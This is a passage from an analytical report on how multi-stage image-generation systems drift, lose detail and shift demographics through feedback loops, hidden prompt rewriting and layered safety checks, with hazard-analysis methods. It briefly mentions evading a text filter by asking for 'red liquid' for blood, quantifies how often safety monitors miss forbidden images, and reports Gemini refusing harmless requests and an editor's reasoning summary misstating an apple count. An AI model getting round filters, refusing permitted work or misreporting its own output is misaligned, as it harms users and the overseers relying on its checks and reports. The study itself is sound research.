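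K-means divides any data into k groups, even data spread out evenly, so finding 12 groups is not in itself evidence of convergence. The paper reports no baseline to compare this number with, such as the result of the same procedure on the starting prompts or on LLaVA's descriptions of 700 varied photographs. Some groups are also broad. One covers domestic scenes and food, and another covers landscapes and animals, so an ordinary collection of stock photographs might fill many of the same groups.

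The method found between 14 and 20 groups at each temperature but only 12 when all the temperatures were pooled. Hintze and colleagues took the lower number as a sign that runs at different temperatures share destinations. Shared destinations could keep the number from rising, but they can't explain why it fell, because pooling doesn't remove groups that were really separate. The 12 is therefore better read as a rough summary than as a count of destinations.

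The final images of the 100 runs at a temperature of 0.9 are better evidence. They repeatedly show a bridge, a lonely tree, or a room with three tall windows, which is hard to attribute to chance because the prompts were so varied. The loop probably reduces variety, but the paper's phrase "nearly identical visuals" is too strong, because the final images range from sports to cathedrals. Comparing the average distance between runs at the end with the starting average of 0.90 would show how much variety was lost.

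### Which model affects the loop more

To check whether the result depended on their choice of models, Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs from the same 40 prompts. The final pictures again fell into groups of similar scenes, which varied slightly from pair to pair. The team then asked how much each model contributed to the size of the steps between consecutive descriptions. An analysis of variance divides the total squared variation in a measurement among possible sources:

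| Source | Share of the variance in step size |
|---|---|
| Describer | 13.6% |
| Generator | 0.2% |
| Particular pairing of the two | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 85.4% |

The describer clearly affected step size, while the generator's effect was indistinguishable from chance. But most of the variation was between runs of the same pair of models, so it came from the starting prompts and randomness. The measure is also biased towards the describer, because it compares texts that the describer wrote. A describer that varies its wording produces large steps even if the pictures stay the same.

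Step size also doesn't indicate where a run ends. A loop can take large steps between different kinds of lighthouse, or move from a village to a lighthouse in very small steps. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the describer determines where a run ends.

### How biased copying forgets its starting point

A loop with only two scenes, a village and a lighthouse, can explain why the starting prompt loses its influence. Suppose that in each round a village turns into a lighthouse with probability a = 0.03, and a lighthouse turns into a village with probability b = 0.01. If pₜ is the share of runs that show a lighthouse after t rounds, then

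pₜ₊₁ = (1 − b) pₜ + a (1 − pₜ)

The share stops changing when as many runs leave the lighthouse as arrive at it, which happens at

p* = a / (a + b) = 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%

The distance from this level shrinks by the same factor every round:

pₜ − p* = (1 − a − b)ᵗ (p₀ − p*)

If every run starts with a village, 25% of runs show a lighthouse after 10 rounds and 74% after 100. If every run starts with a lighthouse, 75% show one after 100 rounds. By then, the starting image has little effect on the result, even though each copy has at least a 97% chance of keeping the subject.

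If both errors were ten times rarer, the long-run share would still be 75%, but the loop would take longer to reach it. The share would be 50% if the two errors were equally common. Predicting the direction of the drift therefore requires the rate of each error, not just the average accuracy. Someone who knew both rates from a single round could predict the long-run result, so it wouldn't be emergent under the working definition. The real loop has the same basic structure, since each description depends only on the previous one and on random numbers, but it has far too many possible scenes for anyone to measure every error rate.

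In the example, individual runs never settle permanently. A run that reaches the lighthouse stays there for 100 rounds on average and then leaves. Hintze and colleagues tried some runs of 1,000 rounds but did not analyse them systematically. They report that the scene reached after 100 rounds seemed stable, with occasional later changes. Hintze told the press that some runs switched to another generic scene after several hundred rounds (Milton, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*). A hundred rounds may therefore be too few to show whether a run has settled permanently.

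Chains of people show similar drift. Hintze and colleagues cite Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people reproduced stories or pictures from memory and passed them on, and the content moved towards what they already expected. In later experiments, people learned a mathematical relationship from examples and taught it to the next person. The relationship tended towards a straight rising line, whatever the first person had learned. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies the same kind of experiment to language models and borrows the term "attractor" for the stable forms these changes lead to.

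Hintze and colleagues say that people who exchange drawings and can respond to each other keep more variety, and they suspect that the lack of such feedback contributes to convergence in their loop. They did not run human chains with the same prompts, so their experiment can't show whether models lose variety faster than people do.

These loops differ from model collapse, in which models lose variety because developers train them on generated data. The models' weights never change in the loops, and a new prompt starts afresh. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, analysed simplified text and image models that retrain on each other's output. They proved that the models lose variety, and that regularly adding outside material stops them from losing all of it.

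### Drift without a common destination

In an earlier experiment, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o describe pictures and DALL-E 3 draw new ones from the descriptions. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the runs did not converge. They started from 60 photographs, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and produced 40 generations from each. One run began with a child with a red frisbee on a beach. The child was gone by the fifth generation, and the nineteenth showed robed figures around a cosmic pattern.

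The original subject was still present in 68% of runs at generation 10 and in 40% at generation 39. Pictures within a run went through short stable periods, averaging about six generations, but similarity between neighbouring pictures did not keep rising. Pictures from different runs did not become more alike. The similarity score could have missed some changes, however. Runs that began with toilets scored as the most stable, partly because the bathroom often remained after the toilet had gone.

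This result limits how far the findings of Hintze and colleagues apply, though the two experiments differ in several ways. GPT-4o could write far more than LLaVA's 50 words per description, so more detail could survive each round. DALL-E 3 also rewrites prompts, which may have added new details. The similarity score compares individual pictures, so it might not show that many runs had ended in the same broad kind of scene. Conde and colleagues found that drawing lost slightly more than describing. That doesn't contradict the 13.6% figure for describers, because they compared each picture with its description, while Hintze and colleagues compared one description with the next.

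*Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same two models and found substantial losses within five rounds. Even when the starting prompt contained only one thing, that thing disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. A constant loss of about 6% per round would produce this figure, so a single-round test could make the system look quite reliable.

Zhao and colleagues also ran 400 pairs of things, such as a cow and a can of cola, three times each. For 246 of the pairs, at least one run lost the combination. The pairs that survived best in OpenAI's system also tended to survive in systems from StepFun and Alibaba's Qwen team, with correlations of about 0.5. Similarity in meaning or appearance between the two things had almost no power to predict whether a pair survived. They attribute the pattern to how often the things appear together in training data, which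 is plausible but hard to check for closed models.

### Bias in exchanges between models

A describer can also leave out details about who is in the picture, which the generator then has to fill in. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) paired a newer LLaVA model with Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used photographs from PHASE, a collection of everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, a collection of faces labelled by emotion. Extra rounds changed little in small trials, so the main experiment used only one round of describing and redrawing.

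The table compares the people in the original and redrawn pictures. All the labels describe how people look. The shares for sports and for happy people in PHASE come from the paper's counts of pictures.

| Original pictures | Group | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Women | 59% | 92% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Happy faces, RAF-DB | People aged 40 or over | 25% | 8% |
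| Happy people, PHASE | Women | 50% | 77% |
| Dance and music, PHASE | Women | 23% | 66% |
| Sports, PHASE | Women | 9% | 20% |

The instructions explain much of this. Dogan and colleagues told LLaVA to describe only the emotion or activity, and most descriptions used neutral words such as "person". The generator then drew whatever kind of person it usually draws for such a prompt. For happy faces, the agreement between the original and redrawn gender was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two-scene example, a + b = 1 when the new picture doesn't depend on the old one, and the share then reaches its long-run level in one round.

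Someone who knew that the descriptions omitted gender, and who had asked the generator for "a happy person" many times, could have predicted most of the shift. Someone who tested only the describer might have praised its neutral wording. As in OpenAI's case of the male chief executives, a step that seems harmless by itself changes who appears in the pictures, although only OpenAI's case involved a change to the training data.

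The shift doesn't always follow stereotypes. More women appeared in pictures of sport after the redrawing, although people often associate sport with men. LLaVA became better at recognising sports in the redrawn pictures, but the gap in its accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women widened from 4 to 8 percentage points.

The size of the shifts is uncertain because people labelled the original photographs, while a LLaVA model labelled the redrawn ones. If LLaVA tends to label people as younger, or as female more often, than human labellers do, that difference would look like drift. Running LLaVA on the original photographs would test this. Dogan and colleagues also suggest that LLaVA relied on irrelevant features such as hair, but in the PHASE pictures its measured attention was divided almost equally among hair, face, body and background, roughly as expected if it had no preference.

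### Single models that both read and draw

If drift came only from a mismatch between two separately trained models, a single model that both captions and generates images should avoid it. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, along with BLIP3-o, which has a separate diffusion stage, and the pair LLaVA and Stable Diffusion XL. The tests used 400 captioned pictures and measured how similar later captions were to the original, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

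The best systems began with scores of about 0.65 to 0.70. BAGEL, a single model with 14 billion parameters, stayed near 0.65, while VILA-U, also a single model, fell below 0.40 despite good scores on ordinary one-pass tests. Positions and attribute binding degraded most. The separate pair kept individual objects well but preserved the scene as a whole poorly. BAGEL is the largest of the single models and was trained on different data, so its stability may have little to do with combining the two jobs in one model.

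Other evidence suggests that combining image reading and drawing in a single model isn't enough to keep content consistent. *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* (2025) used 1,000 images and found that single models were not consistently better than specialised ones at preserving content through a cycle. *Modal Aphasia* reports on single models that can redraw famous film artwork almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when they describe it in words. Even BAGEL drifts further with every pass, according to *LatentUMM* (2026), which reduces the drift with training that aligns the model's reading and drawing.

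### Repeated editing

Editing a picture repeatedly creates a loop without any descriptions, because each edited picture becomes the input for the next edit. Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Banana100* with Google's Nano Banana Pro. In most runs they asked for an exact copy 100 times in a row. Visible noise appeared after about 5 to 10 steps. The model also stopped following simple instructions. In one run, when asked to add one apple at a time to a table, it stayed at seven apples for three steps, although its reasoning summary gave the count as eight, and then it added a whole row.

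Automatic quality checks often missed the damage. One picture's score on BRISQUE, a common measure where lower is better, improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, although the picture had become very noisy. Of 23 such measures, only two, both recent and based on large vision-language models, detected the decline in all 12 copied pictures. Nano Banana Pro's reasoning summaries first mentioned the noise after 20 to 37 steps on average, depending on the picture. A system that edits a picture repeatedly until a quality score improves could therefore make the picture worse.

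Three other editors, including the open models FLUX.2 and Qwen Image Edit, also degraded the pictures, each in its own way, so Google's invisible watermark can't be the only cause. A more general cause is the autoencoder, because the whole picture passes through it at every step. *REED-VAE* (2025) found that 5 to 10 rounds of compressing and rebuilding caused significant damage, even without editing or a diffusion model. A developer could discover this problem by running the autoencoder alone in a loop, but the usual test of a single reconstruction would make it look nearly perfect.

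The damage also affects parts of the picture that nobody asked to change. In an example from *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), an earlier Nano Banana model filled in a comic page one panel at a time, and a girl's expression in the first panel changed when the model drew the third.

Loops through text and loops through pictures accumulate different errors. A description can't carry pixel noise, so every new picture is clean, but anything the description omits is lost. When a model edits the picture instead, both the content and the noise carry over to the next round. Tang and colleagues saw this trade-off when they had the model reduce a picture to patches of colour and outlines and then rebuild it, which removed the noise but changed the content over repeated rounds.

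Systems differ in how many successive edits they can make before the image degrades. *FreqEdit* (2025) found that FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image remained reliable for about five edits before the images became severely damaged. In an example from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a critic model generated corrections for an editing model to make. The first two edits mostly preserved the scene, but later ones covered it with speckles. Extra training can reduce such damage, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows sequences of ten edits that remain largely free of it. Without the part of the training that protects identity, the model still followed the instructions, but by the tenth edit a chef had become a noticeably different person.

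## Records of public use and hazard analyses

When a company releases a pipeline, users try prompts that the testers never thought of. In July 2022, users of DALL-E 2 discovered a stage that OpenAI had added to its pipeline without describing it.

### Words on blank signs

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Early users had complained about biased pictures. The change applied "at the system level" to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting figure. If 12 is the ratio of two percentages, the first was at most about 8%, and the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from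 8% to 96%.

The announcement didn't explain how the change worked. Offert and Phan point out in *A Sign That Spells* (2022) that someone comparing pictures from before and after would have assumed OpenAI had improved either the sampling or the model. But on the day of the announcement, Andy Baio, a Twitter user, tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 returned pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts.

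Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A version asking for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one asking for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

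Zhang's first prompt mentioned a person but no race or gender, so an editing stage probably added "black". The generator would then have received "a person holding a sign that says black". It could not distinguish the added word from the user's words, and in ordinary English the last word of that sentence is the text on the sign, so it wrote "BLACK" there. The person holding the sign was also Black, as the edit intended. DALL-E 2 had used one word twice, as it did when it drew both an animal and a wooden club for "bat".

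People tend to share striking results, so nobody knows how many unfinished prompts produced nothing unusual. Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt, and these words were all the kind someone would add to diversify pictures of people. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the main point.

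| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The change affects prompts about a person of unspecified race or gender | OpenAI's announcement |
| The system adds a race and gender to the prompt | Users' inference, later confirmed by the spokesperson |
| The choice is weighted by the world's population | The spokesperson |
| The added words go at the end of the prompt | Users' inference from the signs |

Separate tests of the two stages would probably have found nothing wrong. An editor that turns "a firefighter" into "a firefighter, female" works as intended, and so does a generator that writes "black" on a sign when the prompt ends with "a sign that says black". The fault arises because the editor passes plain text to the generator, and in plain text an instruction about the person looks the same as words for the sign. Someone who knew that the editor added words at the end, and who thought of unfinished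 prompts, could have predicted the result without running the system. By the working test, the behaviour was therefore not emergent for OpenAI's engineers, although it surprised others.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford similarly told New Scientist that the change was a "sticking plaster". They are right that the generator's own tendencies stayed the same, but the pictures did become more varied, as Offert and Phan acknowledge.

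### Where the imbalance comes from

The editor was meant to correct a strong gender imbalance in the pictures people got from prompts that didn't specify gender. One possible explanation for the imbalance is that the generator exaggerates its training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public.

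They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]", and generated 500 pictures for each combination. For comparison, they sampled 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. A face detector picked out pictures with a single face, and CLIP classified the person as male or female. They kept only the pictures for which CLIP gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

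A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so their share was 15 percentage points further from 50% in the generated images (40 − 25). Across all occupations and prompts, the gender split was on average 12.57 points further from 50% in the generated images than in the training images.

However, 59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions of women mentioned it, compared with 30% of the captions of men. If a quarter of all the pictures of mechanics showed women, removing the captions that state a gender would leave 8% of the original set showing women (0.25 × 0.32) and 52.5% showing men (0.75 × 0.70). The women's share would then fall to 13% without any model amplifying the imbalance. For engineers,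 only 10% of the pictures whose captions had no gender words showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

The prompts and captions also differed in meaning. Many training captions with "president" were about the head of a company or club, while the generator usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the captions whose text embeddings were closest to the prompts. Finally, they used the original captions as prompts, which removed the difference in meaning altogether.

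| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Random captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, without gender words | 2.05 |

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing two different kinds of text. The amount that remained depended on the prompt. With the closest captions and no gender words, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could even reverse which gender appeared more often. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

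The figures have several weaknesses. The team left out occupations whose majority switched from one gender to the other, so the averages don't cover the largest changes of that kind. The team used CLIP to assess the pictures, and Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the assessment could share a bias. The team couldn't measure how much of the imbalance came from CLIP, because its training data isn't public.

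Someone who types "an engineer" still gets few women, whatever the cause. The audit shows that a developer could have predicted this well from the share of women among training images with captions like the prompt, but poorly from their share among all training images of engineers. An editor is an effective remedy because, in the audit, Stable Diffusion drew the stated gender 98.41% of the time when a caption included one.

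### Prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3

DALL-E 2's editor seems to have added a few words to the prompt. In DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrites the whole prompt, partly because the generator was trained on long captions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 also removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms, and specifies what people look like.

In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI changed the rewriting instructions so that ChatGPT would describe people more diversely, and also tried a second rewriting model after ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on a set of tests of the desired behaviour. OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

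| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewriter | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

This is one of the few published tests to compare two changes together, each change alone, and neither. With GPT-4 as the second rewriter, the interaction is 75.3 − 64.0 − 71.6 + 60.8 = 0.5 points, so the combined gain is almost the sum of the two separate gains. With GPT-3.5, the interaction is 2.8 points. OpenAI still launched DALL-E 3 with only the tuned instructions, which scored 64.0, because a second rewriter would have made the system slower and more complex.

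The evaluation checked whether the rewriter changed the right prompts and how it distributed race and gender among them. A rewriter could do well on this test and still cause a fault like the signs, which is visible only in the picture. OpenAI gives an example of the generator applying one person's description to another. The prompt described a concert with a woman playing the violin and a man playing the guitar, and specified only the man's race. When he was described as "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but "African" did not have the same effect.

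Early versions of the rewriter also made too many changes, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human. A rule such as "specify the race and gender of people" works only if the rewriter recognises when a prompt is about people.

The safety filters also made errors when the prompt was a poor guide to the picture. A user could get past a text filter by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. OpenAI first trained its filter for sexual images with labels based mostly on the prompts, but prompts flagged as unsafe often produced safe pictures, so many labels were wrong. The first version caught one of 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. After OpenAI cleaned the labels, added artificial examples with small offensive areas, and had the filter examine three crops of each picture, it caught 50.

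Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and writer, calls hidden rewriting "shadow prompting". In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (2023), he argues that companies should disclose it, partly because the rewriting prevents outsiders from studying the generator's biases. He also says that connecting two complex models increases their complexity "exponentially". This is hard to test as stated, and the nearly additive scores above suggest that the claim does not hold for every combination.

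### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after the chatbot drew historically implausible pictures, including German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. In a blog post that month, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

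Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning affected the prompts, the generator or both, so it is unclear whether the fault arose between stages. If a rewriter was responsible, the mechanism resembles the one behind DALL-E 3's unwanted people. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, but the date and country make some races much more likely than others. A rule that checks only whether a prompt mentions race would treat it the same as "a firefighter". Either way, Google could have found the problem before release by testing a small set of historical prompts.

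### ChatGPT Images in 2026

OpenAI has since moved image generation into its language models. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as "embedded natively" in GPT-4o, whereas DALL-E 3 was a separate model that received a written prompt. The finished product still has several stages, most of them for safety.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how several models handle a request for a picture. Text classifiers first check the request and can refuse it. In "thinking mode", the system then reasons about the request and can search the web. A separate reasoning model, the monitor, checks the text and any pictures that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

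OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The company then measured how many of the forbidden pictures each layer of checks would have caught.

| Measurement | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 22.0% | 6.7% |
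| Forbidden pictures caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outcomes overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Judged alone, the checks look much worse in thinking mode, where they miss 12.5% of forbidden pictures instead of 3.9%. But the user sees a forbidden picture only if the generator makes one and the checks miss it:

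P(shown) = P(forbidden) × P(missed | forbidden)

Users would therefore see forbidden pictures in 0.9% of cases in standard mode (0.220 × 0.039) and 0.8% in thinking mode (0.067 × 0.125). OpenAI explains that the thinking model turns many harmful requests into safe ones. This probably removes the most obvious cases and leaves forbidden pictures that are harder to catch. A developer who combined standard mode's catch rate with thinking mode's generation rate would have expected users to see forbidden pictures in only about 0.3% of cases.

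The two layers catch each other's misses almost as well as independent checks would. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of forbidden pictures in standard mode, compared with 3.9% in the test. The excess amounts to about seven pictures and could be chance. In thinking mode, the expected share is 12.0% and the measured share is 12.5%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that in September 2026 the company added a check that examines an uploaded picture and the editing instruction together. Checks on each input alone could miss cases where an ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction are harmful in combination. On a new set of adversarial prompts, 1.09% of the outcomes with the larger of the two new models and 1.41% with the smaller were forbidden pictures that the user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these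 differences was statistically significant.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. For sexual content, the larger model produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of the prompts, but the checks stopped nearly all the rest, and forbidden pictures got through in 0.52% of outcomes. For wrongdoing, 86.9% of the pictures were safe, yet forbidden pictures got through in 2.86% of outcomes. Leaving out the safe pictures, the checks failed in about 0.6% of cases for sexual content and 22% for wrongdoing.

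The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 leave out much of what a forecaster would need. They don't describe the generator's architecture, say which model does the reasoning, or report how often the general checks block harmless requests. They also don't say whether the generator still receives a rewritten prompt or whether the system has instructions about the race and gender of people. If the language model now passes information to the generator in a form other than text, a fault like the signs may be impossible, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

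Public use will probably reveal more emergent behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports a total of 4 billion generated pictures a week. At that volume, a fault that affects one picture in a million would appear 4,000 times a week, but a test of 3,000 prompts would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

### Two methods for finding faults in advance

Engineers who design aircraft and power plants must find faults before users do, so they use systematic methods to look for them. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two of these methods to text-to-image systems.

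Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into parts or steps and lists what each should do. For each function, the analysts write down the ways it could fail, along with the effects, the causes and the means of detection. They then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Rismani and colleagues considered a developer who forgets to filter sensitive data from a training set. They scored this failure 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 80. A filter that also removes harmless data scored 8 × 7 × 2 = 112, so it ranked as a higher priority despite being less severe. The scores are judgements, and multiplying them can give a false impression of precision.

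System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from what people could lose, such as quality, diversity or reputation, and the hazards that could lead to these losses. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to perform it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon. Finally, they look for causes, including ones that can arise when no part has broken, such as missing feedback or control based on mistaken assumptions about the part being controlled.

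To learn how people build and use these systems, the team held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated text-to-image models. It applied both methods to the preparation of training data, the integration of several models into a product, and an artist's use of that product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours per topic.

For model integration, the team assumed a product with three stages: a filter for adult content in prompts, a generator that makes 16 pictures, and a filter for adult content in the pictures. They used FMEA to identify 14 ways these stages could fail. For instance, the prompt filter might become outdated (risk priority number 294) or reject harmless prompts (245).

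STPA identified 16 unsafe control actions, several of which involved people. For example, a team might set an unsuitable threshold for a filter, or design a new filter too late for the launch. Rismani and colleagues also noticed that in their diagram the product team, which adjusts the generator, never sees the output filter's results, so the team could keep making the same mistake without knowing.

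### Applying both methods to the signs

Neither list could have included the signs, because the assumed product has no prompt editor. Both methods share this limit, because analysts can only examine the stages they know about. An outside analyst in July 2022 would have missed the editor for the same reason. OpenAI's own staff knew about it, so it is fairer to ask what they would have found with these methods.

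In an FMEA, the editor's function would be to add a race and gender to prompts that describe a person without them. Four of the failure types that Rismani and colleagues used would give these entries:

| Type of failure | Possible entry for a prompt editor | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | It never adds anything | None known |
| Partial function | It misses some prompts about people | None known |
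| Excessive function | It adds words where they don't belong | People added to scenes by early DALL-E 3 |
| Unintended function | The added words change something other than the person | The signs |

The last row could lead an analyst to the fault, but only if the analyst thought of a sign. Even then, the fault might have received little attention. Plausible scores of 3 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection multiply to 48, well below the 80 for the missing data filter. The analyst would probably have scored the harm of a strange word in a picture, but OpenAI was harmed more because the words exposed an edit it hadn't explained.

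STPA comes closer, because it examines the message from the editor to the generator. The control action is "add words to the prompt", and the analyst asks when this would be unsafe. An analyst looking for causes would also find that the editor relies on the generator to apply the added words to the person, and that it receives no feedback from the finished picture. Questioning whether the generator would apply the words that way would give the analyst a good reason to try prompts in which they could mean something else. Rismani and colleagues also listed reputation among the losses, so exposure of the edit would count as a harm.

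All this is much easier to see in hindsight. Both methods leave the analyst to choose which circumstances to consider, and a prompt can be unusual in endless ways. Neither method would have estimated how often the signs would appear, except as a guess at the occurrence score. An analyst who thought of unfinished prompts could have tested the idea quickly by running a few dozen through the joined system.

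Rismani and colleagues compared their results with published research and news reports and found some failures that they hadn't seen discussed elsewhere. They did not check their forecasts against later events, and they acknowledge that validation is difficult when the predicted failures haven't happened yet. They listed 47 failure modes and 47 unsafe control actions across the three topics, enough that some would probably come true by chance. To measure how well the methods work, researchers could give analysts the design of an older product, including its prompt editor, without telling them what went wrong, and count how many real faults and false alarms the analysts predict.
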